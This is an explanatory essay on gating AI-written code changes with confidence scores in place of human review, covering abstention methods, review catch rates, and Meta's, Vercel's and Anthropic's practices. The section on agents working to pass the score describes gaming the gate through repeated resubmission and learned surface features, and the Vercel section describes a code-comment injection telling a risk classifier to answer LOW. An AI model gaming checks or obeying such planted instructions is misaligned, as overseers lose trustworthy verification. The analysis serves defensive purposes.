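Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, apply this kind of guarantee to code. Their system, CodeRefuser, decides whether a model should decline a task because it is unlikely to solve it. If $c$ of $n$ sampled programs are correct, the chance that $k$ programs drawn from them are all wrong is

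$$H@k = \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The researchers set $k$ to 3 and the target $\alpha$ to 0.2, with 90% confidence. If 16 of 64 programs are correct, $H@3$ is 0.42, so the model should decline. If 27 are correct, $H@3$ is 0.19, so the model should go ahead.

The researchers calibrated the system on tasks that came with reliable tests, so they could compute $H@3$ directly and see which thresholds kept the risk below the target. New tasks have no such tests, so the model writes 64 programs and 64 test cases of its own, and the system groups programs that give the same outputs. The model proceeds if a large enough share of the programs falls into one group or, in another version, if the entropy of the groups is low enough.

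Some of the model's test cases are invalid, and these can make correct programs give different results. If the task is to compute the $n$th Fibonacci number and a test uses a negative $n$, one correct program may return 0 while another crashes. CodeRefuser discards tests that crash many programs or produce widely varying outputs. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval, this raised the share of justified refusals from 44% to 73%.

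The choice of score greatly affects coverage. On MBPP with the same model, CodeRefuser met the target by declining about 30% of tasks. A score based on perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to its own text, had to decline more than 80%. In a separate comparison, the perplexity method still did worse than CodeRefuser when given four times as many samples.

Zhou and colleagues also calibrated on MBPP and tested on HumanEval. They report no significant decline, and for three of the four models the share of justified refusals changed little or rose. For Qwen the share fell from 73% to 41%, though the HumanEval test set had only about 66 tasks. Both benchmarks consist of short Python functions, so even perfect transfer between them would be weak evidence that the calibration would hold on a company's codebase.

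The guarantee is also too weak to justify using code unread. In the example with 27 correct programs, the task qualifies although 37 of the 64 programs are wrong, so someone still has to work out which program to use. The average also counts declined tasks as zero risk, so if the model declines 30% of tasks, the average $H@3$ among the rest can be as high as 0.29 without breaking the target. The paper also states that each individual task stays below the target with 90% confidence. A bound on the average doesn't imply this, although more than 90% of tasks did stay below the target in the experiments.

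The method needs programs that always give the same output for the same input. It also needs many samples, which require little compute for a short function but would require a lot for a coding agent that takes dozens of steps per attempt.

### When no threshold can meet the target

GPT-5.2-Codex passed 35 of 100 tasks in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. If a team wanted at most 10% errors among the patches it accepted, even a perfect score could accept only the 35 good patches and 3 or 4 bad ones. The other 61 would need review. Kotte gives the general rule. If a share $\mu$ of all outputs is wrong and $\mu$ is above the target $\alpha$, then

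$$\text{share held back} \ge \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

For an 85% success rate, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached on LiveCodeBench, a team must hold back at least about 6% of outputs. It can calculate this minimum from its success rate before collecting any scores. Real scores rank outputs imperfectly, so the team has to hold back more. If a score is uninformative, the team can be sure of meeting the target only by accepting nothing.

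Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target error rate. The tasks were extracting names and data fields from text, answering questions and classifying answers, and none involved code. For target error rates of 20% or less, the most efficient of three statistical bounds could certify only 80 combinations.

A good AUROC doesn't prevent this, because meeting a strict target depends on the errors with the highest confidence. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) measured disagreement among sampled answers to factual questions. For Qwen3-4B on trivia, this score had an AUROC of 0.84, but many wrong answers showed no disagreement because the model gave the same wrong answer every time. No threshold on the score could reject them without also rejecting the correct answers that showed no disagreement.

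For another small model on biomedical questions, scores of this kind could not bring the error rate below 15% unless the system declined nearly every question. The researchers chose thresholds from the observed error rate without a safety margin, and when the target was strict, the error rate on new questions was well above it. Adding a second signal, a classifier trained on the model's internal activations to predict correctness, generally helped. CodeRefuser would also go ahead if all 64 programs misread the task in the same way.

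### Averages can hide a bad group

Suppose a gate accepts 1,000 changes. Of these, 900 are routine, and 2% of those are faulty. The other 100 affect payments, and 30% of those are faulty. The overall error rate is 4.8%, which meets a 5% target. If the team starts a payments project and the share of payment changes doubles, the overall rate rises to 7.6%, even though the model is no worse at either kind of change.

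Salem and colleagues found this problem with three small models on multiple-choice questions. When the mix of question types shifted moderately, using a single threshold led to error rates above the target in up to 47% of trials. They instead arrange questions in a tree of groups, such as subjects divided by difficulty, and give each group its own threshold. Their method checks a question against the threshold for its most specific group and, if it fails, against those for broader groups. They set each broader threshold using only the calibration questions that remained unanswered at the narrower levels, because those tend to be harder.

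To keep the chance of any group missing its target below $\delta$, the method divides $\delta$ by the number of groups. For a 1% target with $\delta = 0.1$, a single threshold needs 230 accepted cases without a failure. With ten groups, each group needs 459, or 4,590 in total. A team would struggle to collect 459 accepted cases for a rare but dangerous kind of change.

On one set of science questions, the group thresholds produced no violations for two of the three models but reduced the share of questions answered by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, these models either answered nothing or still exceeded the target slightly in one group. The version used here reuses the same data to set successive thresholds, which weakens the formal guarantee. The possible error from this reuse was below 1 percentage point on average but reached 34 points in the worst case on a small dataset.

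Group thresholds also cover only the groups the team thought to define. If a model is unreliable with one internal library and nobody defined a group for it, the thresholds don't protect changes that use the library.

### Fresh labels after every change

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. In Kotte's experiments, when the base error rate on a new dataset was above the target, the old threshold missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold as results came in fixed none of the 14 at any of the seven speeds tested, but it cut violations from 60% to 4% when the change was gradual.

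A different monitor, which received the correct answer for every case, certified none of the 16 transfers, so it gave no false assurance. A gate rarely has those answers, because nobody reviews the changes it accepts. To notice a shift, a team therefore has to keep reviewing a random sample of accepted changes, since waiting for outages would miss faults that take months to appear.

A new model version changes both the success rate and what a given score means, and a new codebase or kind of task can too. Salem and colleagues found that recalibrating on new data could restore their guarantees after a change in the prompt alone, so even an edit to the agent's instructions is a reason to check the scores again.

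When the stakes are high, a company may switch models before it can collect enough clean cases. The \$1 million case requires 15,000 of them, so a company with 1,000 high-scoring changes a week would need to review every one for 15 weeks.

### When the agent works to pass the score

A score's accuracy depends on how the outputs were produced. Suppose an agent always solves 70 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 30, and the gate accepts 90% of correct patches and 10% of faulty ones. On the first attempt, 63 correct and 3 faulty patches pass, so 4.5% of the accepted patches are faulty.

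Suppose the agent can submit a new patch whenever the gate rejects one, up to ten attempts per task. If the gate's mistakes are independent across attempts, nearly all 70 correct patches pass, along with about 20 faulty ones. The share of faulty patches among accepted patches rises to 22%. The scorer is as accurate as before, but the agent now has up to ten chances to get a faulty patch accepted on each task it can't solve.

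Training an agent to earn high scores has a stronger effect, because any score depends partly on features that tend to accompany correct code, such as tidy structure or a confident summary. If these are easier to produce than a correct patch, training will favour them, and they will become common in faulty patches too. Similarly, a model can raise an agreement score by writing the same program every time, whether or not the program works.

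Recalibrating on the new outputs would not restore the score's lost ability to distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. Rewarding a model for accurate confidence, as Fan and colleagues did, differs because the reward depends on how well the stated confidence matches test results. Even then, the model can learn to exploit gaps in the tests.

A team can reduce the problem by keeping the gate's score out of the agent's training and hiding it from the agent while it works. If the agent can retry, calibration should use the patches that finally pass, because those are the ones the team would release without human review.

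## How much does the human review being replaced catch?

A gate that lets some faulty changes through may still be an improvement if reviewers would have approved most of them anyway. It is fair to compare the gate with review as a team practises it on a busy day, because a gate rarely replaces a careful reading of every line. The earlier cost examples assumed that a reviewer catches half of all defects. Measured rates range from 14% to 82%, depending on how people reviewed the code and what the researchers counted.

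### What the detection rates count

The highest catch rate comes from formal inspection, which Michael Fagan introduced in the 1970s. Inspectors had set roles and went through the code together in a meeting. According to *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), inspection found 82% of all the defects ever found in the product. That total leaves out defects nobody found, so the true share was probably lower.

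*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) gives the speed and defect detection rate of two kinds of review in five avionics projects at one organisation. Developers who checked their own code covered over 700 lines an hour and found 14% of the defects, even with the help of a static analyser. Peer inspections covered just over 200 lines an hour and found 68%. Developers may have found fewer defects partly because they went faster, but they may also be worse at seeing their own mistakes. If both reviews cost \$100, the confidence threshold for skipping review in the \$2,000 case would be 0.64 at the 14% detection rate and 0.93 at the 68% rate.

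Pull requests usually get a more informal kind of review than either of these. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, cite evidence that projects have fewer defects after release when more people take part in this kind of review. We can't use that association to calculate what share of defects reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many there were to find.

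### What a person adds to an AI reviewer

Many companies considering a gate already use an AI reviewer. They need to know how many bugs a person would catch that the AI reviewer misses.

Yang and colleagues collected bugs that people had found and fixed in 98 open-source projects, and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. They gave these pull requests to AI reviewers without mentioning that there was a bug, and counted a success if the bug was among a reviewer's top five findings. The best reviewer, built on Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge. It also found 64.2% of the bugs that people found only after the merge, which had got past whatever human review the change received.

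The benchmark contains 500 bugs of each kind by design, so it doesn't show what share human reviewers catch. Suppose they catch half of all bugs and the other half surface later. The AI reviewer alone would catch 72%, and the two together would catch 82%. A person reading after the AI reviewer would find about 36% of the bugs it had missed, compared with 50% of all bugs when reading alone, so the threshold in the \$2,000 case would fall from 0.90 to 0.86.

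That estimate may overstate how well the AI reviewer performs. The test measures how many known bugs a reviewer finds, with no penalty for false alarms. On 800 further tasks from one large company's private code, AI reviewers' performance dropped by up to 25.5%, partly because more of those bugs couldn't be recognised from the changed lines alone. However, AI reviewers are improving quickly. The share of open-source bugs found by the best model rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026.

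The estimate also assumes that people review equally well after seeing the AI's comments. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study that casts doubt on this. Expert developers who received AI-generated reviews shifted their attention and found more minor issues, but they did not find more major ones or save any time.

### Review under AI-written volume

Reviewers now have much more code to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests, and the company reached that target ten months later. By then, its engineers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

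| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Almost all of the decline in human review was in reviews with comments. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Because the total number of pull requests also grew, the number with no human review rose about ninefold.

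Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage, since these measures miss many defects and outages. The missing human reviews may have been ones that would have caught little, or the AI reviews may have caught what people used to catch, and the study can't separate these explanations.

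*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the share of merged pull requests with a human review stayed near 80% where the researchers detected no AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests. It fell from about 50% to below 30% for 42 "fleet" accounts, which use automation to submit hundreds of pull requests a quarter.

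Comments declined much further. Among pull requests that a person reviewed, the number of human comments per 1,000 changed lines fell to 36% of its early-2024 level for AI-written changes and 46% for other changes. The paper interprets this as a sign of reduced attention, but reviewers may be writing as many comments as before, as they did at the company in the previous study, on much more code. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code, and the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code would put the rate at 35% of its earlier level.

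A third study, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), found visible human participation in 30.1% of coding agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's when it compared the two within the same popular GitHub projects. Across all 33,596 agent pull requests it examined, 61% had no recorded review and only 15.9% had visible human participation. The low overall figure therefore reflects which projects agents work in more than any reluctance to review their work. The researchers had to count approvals without comment as no review, so the study understates how often a person looked.

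People working without an AI reviewer handled 8% of the reviewed pull requests from agents and 25% of those from humans. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% of those on humans' work. A count of human comments can therefore include many that don't evaluate the code.

In all three studies, AI authorship alone made little difference to whether a person reviewed a change. When comparing pull requests by the same author in the same month, He and colleagues found no significant gap in human review between AI-written ones and others. Bodkin and colleagues did find a gap, but it disappeared when they gave each contributor equal weight. The main pressure on review seems to be the volume of code, which a better coding model won't relieve if it also leads people to submit more.

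### Approving dangerous commands

Human checks can become almost worthless when people have to make the same decision dozens of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced these prompts on most plans with "auto mode", in which a classifier decides whether each action is safe. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment comparing the prompts with auto mode.

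A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers blocked only 6 of them. Adding a person after the classifier would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

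The experiment tested permission prompts, not code review. Reading a one-line command in the middle of other work differs from reading a colleague's change, so the 13.6% can't be used to estimate how many bugs reviewers catch. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study instead of on their own projects, where a mistake would have had worse consequences for them. Anthropic was testing its own product.

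The company's data from real use support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The company still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

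Users approved 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work. People are evidently willing to refuse an agent when the question is substantial and infrequent. A team could take advantage of this by asking for fewer, larger decisions.

### Does showing the score help?

A team could keep its reviewers and show them the confidence score, hoping they read low-scoring code more carefully. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without looking for evidence against it. A reviewer who sees a high score may skim a change they would otherwise have read.

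*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal et al., 2023) tested a finer-grained display with 30 programmers. Each programmer corrected faulty code from OpenAI's Codex model under three conditions: no highlights, highlights on the tokens to which Codex had given the lowest probability, and highlights on the tokens a programmer was most likely to edit.

Highlighting improbable tokens did no better than using no highlights. In one example, it marked a function name that was improbable only because the model could have chosen many other names. The mistake was a 1 that should have been −1, and highlights based on predicted edits marked that part of the code. Programmers with those highlights finished faster and made more targeted edits. The paper's main findings don't include a higher rate of correct programs, so the benefit may be limited to saving time.

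The edit-based highlights also had an advantage that no real tool would have, because they were based on corrections six other programmers had already made to the same code. To create them, the researchers counted how many of the six had changed each token. The researchers suggest training a general version on records of programmers' edits, but the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

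The programmers preferred shading to exact probabilities, which could distract them and slow them down. They also wanted to know why the tool had marked particular code. But preference is a poor guide to whether a display works, because people can be more confident in worse work. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite work by Perry and others in which programmers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code and also more confident in it.

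So a display can improve decisions when it points to likely errors, as the edit-based highlights did. Most scores in earlier sections barely separate good patches from bad ones, so showing them would probably change how much reviewers trust a patch without helping them find its faults. Even written bug reports can draw reviewers' attention to minor problems, as in the controlled study of expert developers.

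Automation bias can also distort a team's test of its gate. If reviewers see a score of 0.95 before they check a sample of high-scoring changes, they may miss more faults and make the gate look safer than it is. Reviewers should record their verdicts before seeing the score.

### What else review does

Most review discussion isn't about bugs. While building their benchmark, Yang and colleagues sampled 8,639 threads of human review comments, after removing very short comments and other obvious noise. A language model then discarded remarks about style, naming, refactoring and the like, along with concerns that were cleared up or declined in the discussion. That left 865 bugs, about one for every ten threads.

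*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* notes that finding defects is still developers' main reason for reviewing code. Review also spreads knowledge and turns up better solutions, so threads that don't identify a defect can be useful too. For example, a reviewer may point out that the team plans to remove the component next month, which even a perfect confidence score wouldn't reveal.

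Reviewers also want somebody to take responsibility for the change. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 people with code review experience for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). Before starting on an AI-written pull request, 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Many also said they asked submitters whether they understood the change and had tested it themselves.

This concern was strongest for changes where passing the tests proves least. The survey asked whether respondents would accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automated tests. For refactoring, which is supposed to reorganise code without changing what it does, 52% would accept the change from a human author but only 20% from an AI. For simple clean-up work, the figures were 86% and 74%. Rahman and colleagues consider these gaps upper limits on the effect of authorship, because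 the human version of the question always came first and the AI version asked specifically about human explanation.

Review is already losing some of these functions. In just over a quarter of the substantive answers about communication, respondents described a more transactional tone with AI-written changes, often with less mentoring. One respondent said that human authors learn from an explanation, whereas a review of AI output can be blunt. People who submit changes they didn't write may also learn less from corrections to them.

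A silent approval puts a person's name on the change but doesn't show that they understood it or discussed it with anyone. A gate could preserve accountability just as well by naming an owner for every change that skips review. Preserving shared knowledge would require more, such as a design discussion before the agent starts or a regular session in which engineers explain recent changes to one another.

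Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter version for companies that develop advanced AI. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, any release that depended on the work would stop until they could. The audits would take relatively little time because they only sample the work. If people failed to understand a quarter of it, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. No company has yet tried the scheme, so its cost and its effect on code quality are unknown.

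### Automate weak review or mend it?

This evidence could mean that human review has become too weak to be worth protecting. People approve far more than they examine, an AI reviewer finds most of the bugs that human reviewers missed, and a company that moved much of its reviewing to AI saw no rise in reverts. If reviewers would otherwise click "approve" without reading, replacing them with a gate may lose almost nothing. *The End of Code Review* draws this conclusion for review in general.

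Review may instead be weak because of how companies organise it. The peer inspections in the avionics projects found 68% of defects, so people can find most faults in the right conditions. Bodkin and colleagues cite 1996 experiments by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked more and showed less automation bias. Handing the work over entirely could also be hard to reverse. Bodkin and colleagues cite Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation can erode the skills people need to supervise it.

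In earlier research by Porter and colleagues, reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found, and changing the review process made almost no difference. A team might therefore catch more defects by sending a difficult change to the person who knows that code than by adding a second approval.

A gate could support this kind of repair by giving reviewers less to read. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours and the code contains one defect per 100 lines. At 700 lines an hour, they read 7,000 lines containing 70 defects and, at the 14% rate, find about 10. At 200 lines an hour, they read 2,000 randomly chosen lines containing 20 defects and, at the 68% rate, find about 14, even though the other 5,000 lines go unread. If a score could steer them to 2,000 lines containing half of the 70 defects, they would find about 24.

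This calculation assumes that speed accounts for the whole difference between the two avionics rates, which is unlikely. It also assumes that reviewers use the time they save to read more slowly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviewers took over much of the work, but human reviewers commented on no more changes than before and approved about twice as many without comment.

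## What do companies that let code merge unreviewed rely on?

Meta, Vercel and Anthropic have each described how they merge some code changes without human review. An AI model reads the code in all three cases, but only Meta describes using a confidence score. The companies depend more on limiting which kinds of change qualify and on undoing bad merges quickly.

### Meta's gates

Adams and colleagues describe Meta's Risk Aware Diff Auto Review (RADAR) system as a funnel in which a diff that fails any check goes to a human reviewer.

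The source of a diff determines which checks apply. Some diffs come from bots that make a fixed transformation, such as moving code from an old programming interface to a new one. Engineers vet the transformation once, and its diffs can then land without an AI review of each. Other diffs come from RACER, an AI agent that follows prewritten prompts called runbooks to do routine jobs such as removing dead code.

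A runbook qualifies only if, over the previous 60 days, it caused no production incidents, had low rates of reverts and human rejections, and landed enough diffs for those rates to be meaningful. Meta also caps each runbook at between 10 and 2,000 diffs a day, and permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. A runbook can fail because of its history of reverts even if another runbook that makes identical edits qualifies. This record partly substitutes for calibration, because Meta can see from it how often a particular kind of output has failed in practice, whatever confidence the model reports.

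When a person writes the diff, RADAR checks the author instead. Authors must either hold an eligible job or have committed more than ten diffs in the past year. They must also belong to an on-call rotation, presumably so that someone is responsible for the service if the change breaks it.

Regardless of who wrote it, code at Meta can't merge unreviewed if it is open source, already requires additional reviews, or is in scope for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), the US law on financial reporting controls. Meta also excludes human-written diffs with certain phrases or file types.

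The next check is the Diff Risk Score. A runbook with a strong safety record can land diffs in the lower-risk half (P50), while other AI sources are limited to the lowest-risk 20%. The default for human authors is the lowest 5%, so a trusted runbook has a much looser limit than an experienced engineer. Organisations within Meta can change these thresholds. One set its threshold for bot diffs so loosely that the score effectively stopped mattering, and it relies on the AI reviewer instead.

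The AI reviewer sorts each change in the diff into categories. Formatting, comments, logging, added tests and the removal of dead code count as safe. Bugs, security vulnerabilities, performance risks and large structural changes are risk signals, and any one of them sends the diff to a human. To accept a diff, the reviewer must place every change in a safe category and report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Adams and colleagues don't compare these ratings with outcomes, so the failure rate of diffs rated 8 is unknown.

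Automated tests and other fixed checks must pass too. Approved bot diffs then wait for a set period, during which a human can still reject them. A human-written diff that passes the checks can land immediately and be reviewed afterwards, and Meta waives that later review too if the diff meets stricter criteria. Once a diff lands, Meta typically releases it in stages while engineers watch for problems and are ready to roll it back.

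### What Meta's ratios compare

By the time of the May 2026 paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them. Meta reverted RADAR's diffs at one third the rate of other diffs, and they caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate.

Meta chose these diffs for their low risk, so the ratios do not show that skipping review is harmless. Selecting by risk score alone could produce a large gap in incident rates. Adams and colleagues give the example of a threshold that flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% contain the remaining 40%, so their incident rate is about one thirteenth of the flagged group's. That gap would exist even if a human reviewed every diff in both groups. RADAR usually selects more narrowly than this, and it also applies the exclusions and the AI reviewer.

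Suppose ordinary diffs cause 100 incidents per 100,000 diffs, and diffs eligible for RADAR would cause 1 per 100,000 with human review. If skipping the review doubled that to 2, RADAR's incident rate would still be one fiftieth of the ordinary rate. The useful comparison is between eligible diffs that humans reviewed and eligible diffs that they didn't, preferably assigned at random. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that nobody assigned the diffs randomly.

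The denominator is also a problem because the paper gives both rates as shares of all the diffs RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that RADAR didn't land. Some presumably went to human reviewers, and some may never have landed. In the extreme case where none landed, none could have been reverted, and the revert rate for the diffs RADAR did land would be a little over half the rate for other diffs instead of a third.

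A footnote gives more direct evidence than the ratios do. Experts at Meta examined every incident and seem to have found none that a human reviewer would have caught, though the footnote's wording is ambiguous. The paper doesn't report how many incidents there were, and the experts don't seem to have examined the reverts in the same way.

During the rollout, Meta also loosened its risk threshold from the 25th percentile to the 50th. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60% of eligible diffs. The paper concludes that safety held steady, but it gives a single revert ratio for all 535,290 diffs from before and after the change. That ratio doesn't show how often the newly eligible diffs between the two thresholds failed.

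The paper reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", but no duration can fall by more than 100%. The figure may mean that human-reviewed diffs took more than three times as long. The paper also reports a 35% cut in the median time that diffs spent waiting for and undergoing review, which is easier to interpret.

### Vercel's 671 unreviewed changes

Meta's figures lack a comparison within the low-risk group, but Vercel, a web-hosting company, published one in April 2026. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a codebase that holds the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and dashboards, and receives over 400 pull requests a week. Each one used to need human approval, and reviewers gave more than half of those approvals without a comment.

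Vercel now has a Gemini model read the code, title and description of each pull request and label it HIGH or LOW risk. HIGH covers authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure. LOW covers styling, documentation, tests, refactoring and features that are switched off. The model has to quote lines from the change before labeling it, and it doesn't report a probability.

Two fixed rules override the model. A pull request that changes 100 or more files is always HIGH, and changes to certain protected parts of the codebase always need a person's approval. These rules matter because the model labelled 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes HIGH, and the rest LOW. Vercel says it tuned the model to produce false alarms rather than miss risky changes, but the model also defaults to LOW when it finds no evidence of risk, which works against that tuning if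 the danger isn't visible in the changed lines.

Vercel introduced the gate in phases. At first the labels had no effect, and engineers spent about three weeks improving the prompt. Then the labels and the reasons for them appeared on each pull request, with a link for reporting errors. LOW changes began merging without a reviewer only after that. Vercel had decided in advance to stop if the revert rate exceeded 5.1% (three times its usual 1.7%), deployment rollbacks tripled, or the team turned against the experiment. The revert limit was loose, because if unreviewed changes made up half of all merges, their revert rate would have had to rise by nearly 7 percentage points to trigger it.

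None of these limits took effect. Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk pull requests that merged without review, and two (0.39%) of the 513 low-risk ones that a person reviewed.

Vercel saw no reverts in 671 unreviewed changes, but its 95% interval for the revert rate extends to 0.6%, which would mean about four reverts in 671. The comparison with reviewed changes is even weaker evidence. Both reverts were of reviewed changes, but that would happen by chance about 19% of the time if skipping review had no effect. Even if skipping review had doubled the revert rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, there would be a 26% chance of seeing no reverts in 671 changes.

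Whether an upper bound of 0.6% is good enough depends on what a fault costs. In the earlier \$2,000 case, skipping review saves money as long as fewer than 10% of changes are faulty, so 0.6% is well within the limit. In the \$1 million case the limit is 0.02%, and the upper bound from Vercel's evidence is nearly 30 times too high. A typo in the documentation would probably cost less than the fault in either case.

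Authors could still ask for a review of low-risk pull requests, and 43% of these got one. If authors asked when they felt unsure, the unreviewed changes would be the safer ones, and the authors' own judgment would have been an extra check. A company that copied the classifier but removed the option to ask for a review could then see more faults. But 70% of the voluntary reviews produced no comments, so many authors may have asked out of habit or to keep colleagues informed.

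Counting reverts also misses some failures. Engineers often fix a fault, especially a small one on a web page, with another change instead of reverting the original. A security hole that nobody has found yet won't have led to a revert either. A feature that was switched off when its code merged can't fail until somebody switches it on, which may be after the counting has stopped. The count can also include changes that caused no failure, since Adams and colleagues note that engineers sometimes revert a change as a precaution.

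Rollbacks followed a similar pattern to reverts, falling from 2.8 to 1.9 a week, and Vercel traced none of them to an unreviewed change. The one rollback linked to an incident involved a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had labelled that change HIGH, and a human reviewer had approved it.

Reviewers seem to have made some use of the time they saved. Their load dropped from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. But Vercel's agent posted a warning on every high-risk pull request, so reviewers may have been following up on those warnings more than finding problems themselves. The share of high-risk changes they approved with almost no scrutiny barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.9%.

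The classifier reads text that the author controls, so an attacker could hide an instruction in a code comment telling it to answer LOW. Vercel removes invisible characters from the input, never automatically approves changes from untrusted authors, and lets the model trigger only an approval or a warning. Vercel describes the worst outcome of a successful attack as a single low-risk change merging unreviewed, but an attacker would have more reason to get a dangerous change labelled LOW. The protected paths and the check on authors defend better against this because they don't depend on the model's answer.

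### The Claude Code team's tiers

Anthropic's Claude Code team, whose coding agent writes about 90% of the team's code, uses three levels of review. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, says the goal is to minimize human review time without increasing reverts or incidents. In its detailed summary of the post, the Japanese technology site @IT describes the levels as follows.

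| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions controlled by a switch | None, if automated review and security checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes; sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and system prompts | One |
| High | The riskiest code and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A classifier assigns each change a tier. A second classifier can require human review even when the tier doesn't, and changes to some parts of the codebase always require it. An ordinary product change therefore still gets human approval, which makes the low tier similar to Vercel's LOW label.

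Before any of this, several AI agents search the change for bugs in parallel. Other agents then vote on each suspected bug, and the system posts it only if enough of them agree. A separate review checks for security problems. Any open finding blocks the merge until somebody fixes it or explains why it can stay. The vote may discard a real bug that only one agent recognised, and code with no findings can still be wrong.

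A gate that relies on a single AI review can miss many faults. On one internal pull request, an agent and the AI reviewer went through more than 50 rounds of fixes and reviews overnight. The team traced the lines that the reviewer kept flagging and found that about 59% had been there since the first round. The reviewer had been finding old faults a few at a time.

This matters more when agents do the repairs, as they commonly do on this team, according to *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026). An agent that can keep resubmitting is more likely to get a faulty change past the reviewer. After the team changed its rules for repeat reviews, the share of internal pull requests that passed in one round rose from 65% to 78%, and the average number of reviews fell from 2.08 to 1.32. Fewer rounds could mean that the reviewer finds more bugs the first time or that it reports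 fewer overall. To check, the team also runs the reviewer daily on known bugs from past reverts and incidents and measures how many it finds.

The team works hard to limit damage after a merge. It reruns the automated checks on each change combined with the latest codebase, since two changes that pass separately can fail together. New behaviour usually goes to Anthropic's employees first, then to users on an early-release channel, then to everyone else. If something goes wrong, engineers can switch the feature off without releasing new software.

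From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests that the team merged more than doubled, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by 20%. The share covers all three tiers, so it doesn't measure how often the team reverted changes that merged without human approval. It could also fall if agents split the same work into more and smaller pull requests.

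The team has no automatic control that tightens approvals when reverts or incidents rise, and its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without human review. For now, the engineers who wrote the changes and an on-call engineer have to notice the rise on a dashboard. Vercel, by contrast, set its stopping rules before it began letting changes merge unreviewed.

Skipping human review also means fewer people learn what is in the code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), nobody on the team keeps a complete picture of the codebase in mind. When team members need to understand part of it, they ask Claude to explain it. That is quick, but it leaves them dependent on the same model that wrote the code.

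### From findings to approvals

Anthropic has gradually moved towards letting AI approve code. Simon Willison, a software developer who interviewed members of the team, reported in July 2026 that they still reviewed critical changes manually and relied more on automated review for the product's "outer layers". The October post also distinguished the team's practice from the product it sold to customers, in which the AI reviewer produced findings and a human still had to approve the change. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* advises customers to use a setting that blocks any merge without a designated code owner's approval.

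In November 2026, Anthropic began selling automatic approval as well. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes a tool that reads a policy file the customer writes. The file sets out which changes Claude may approve and which need a person, and its rules can use the AI reviewer's findings or risk categories that the team describes in ordinary language. The customer therefore makes the most important decision, which is what changes count as routine.

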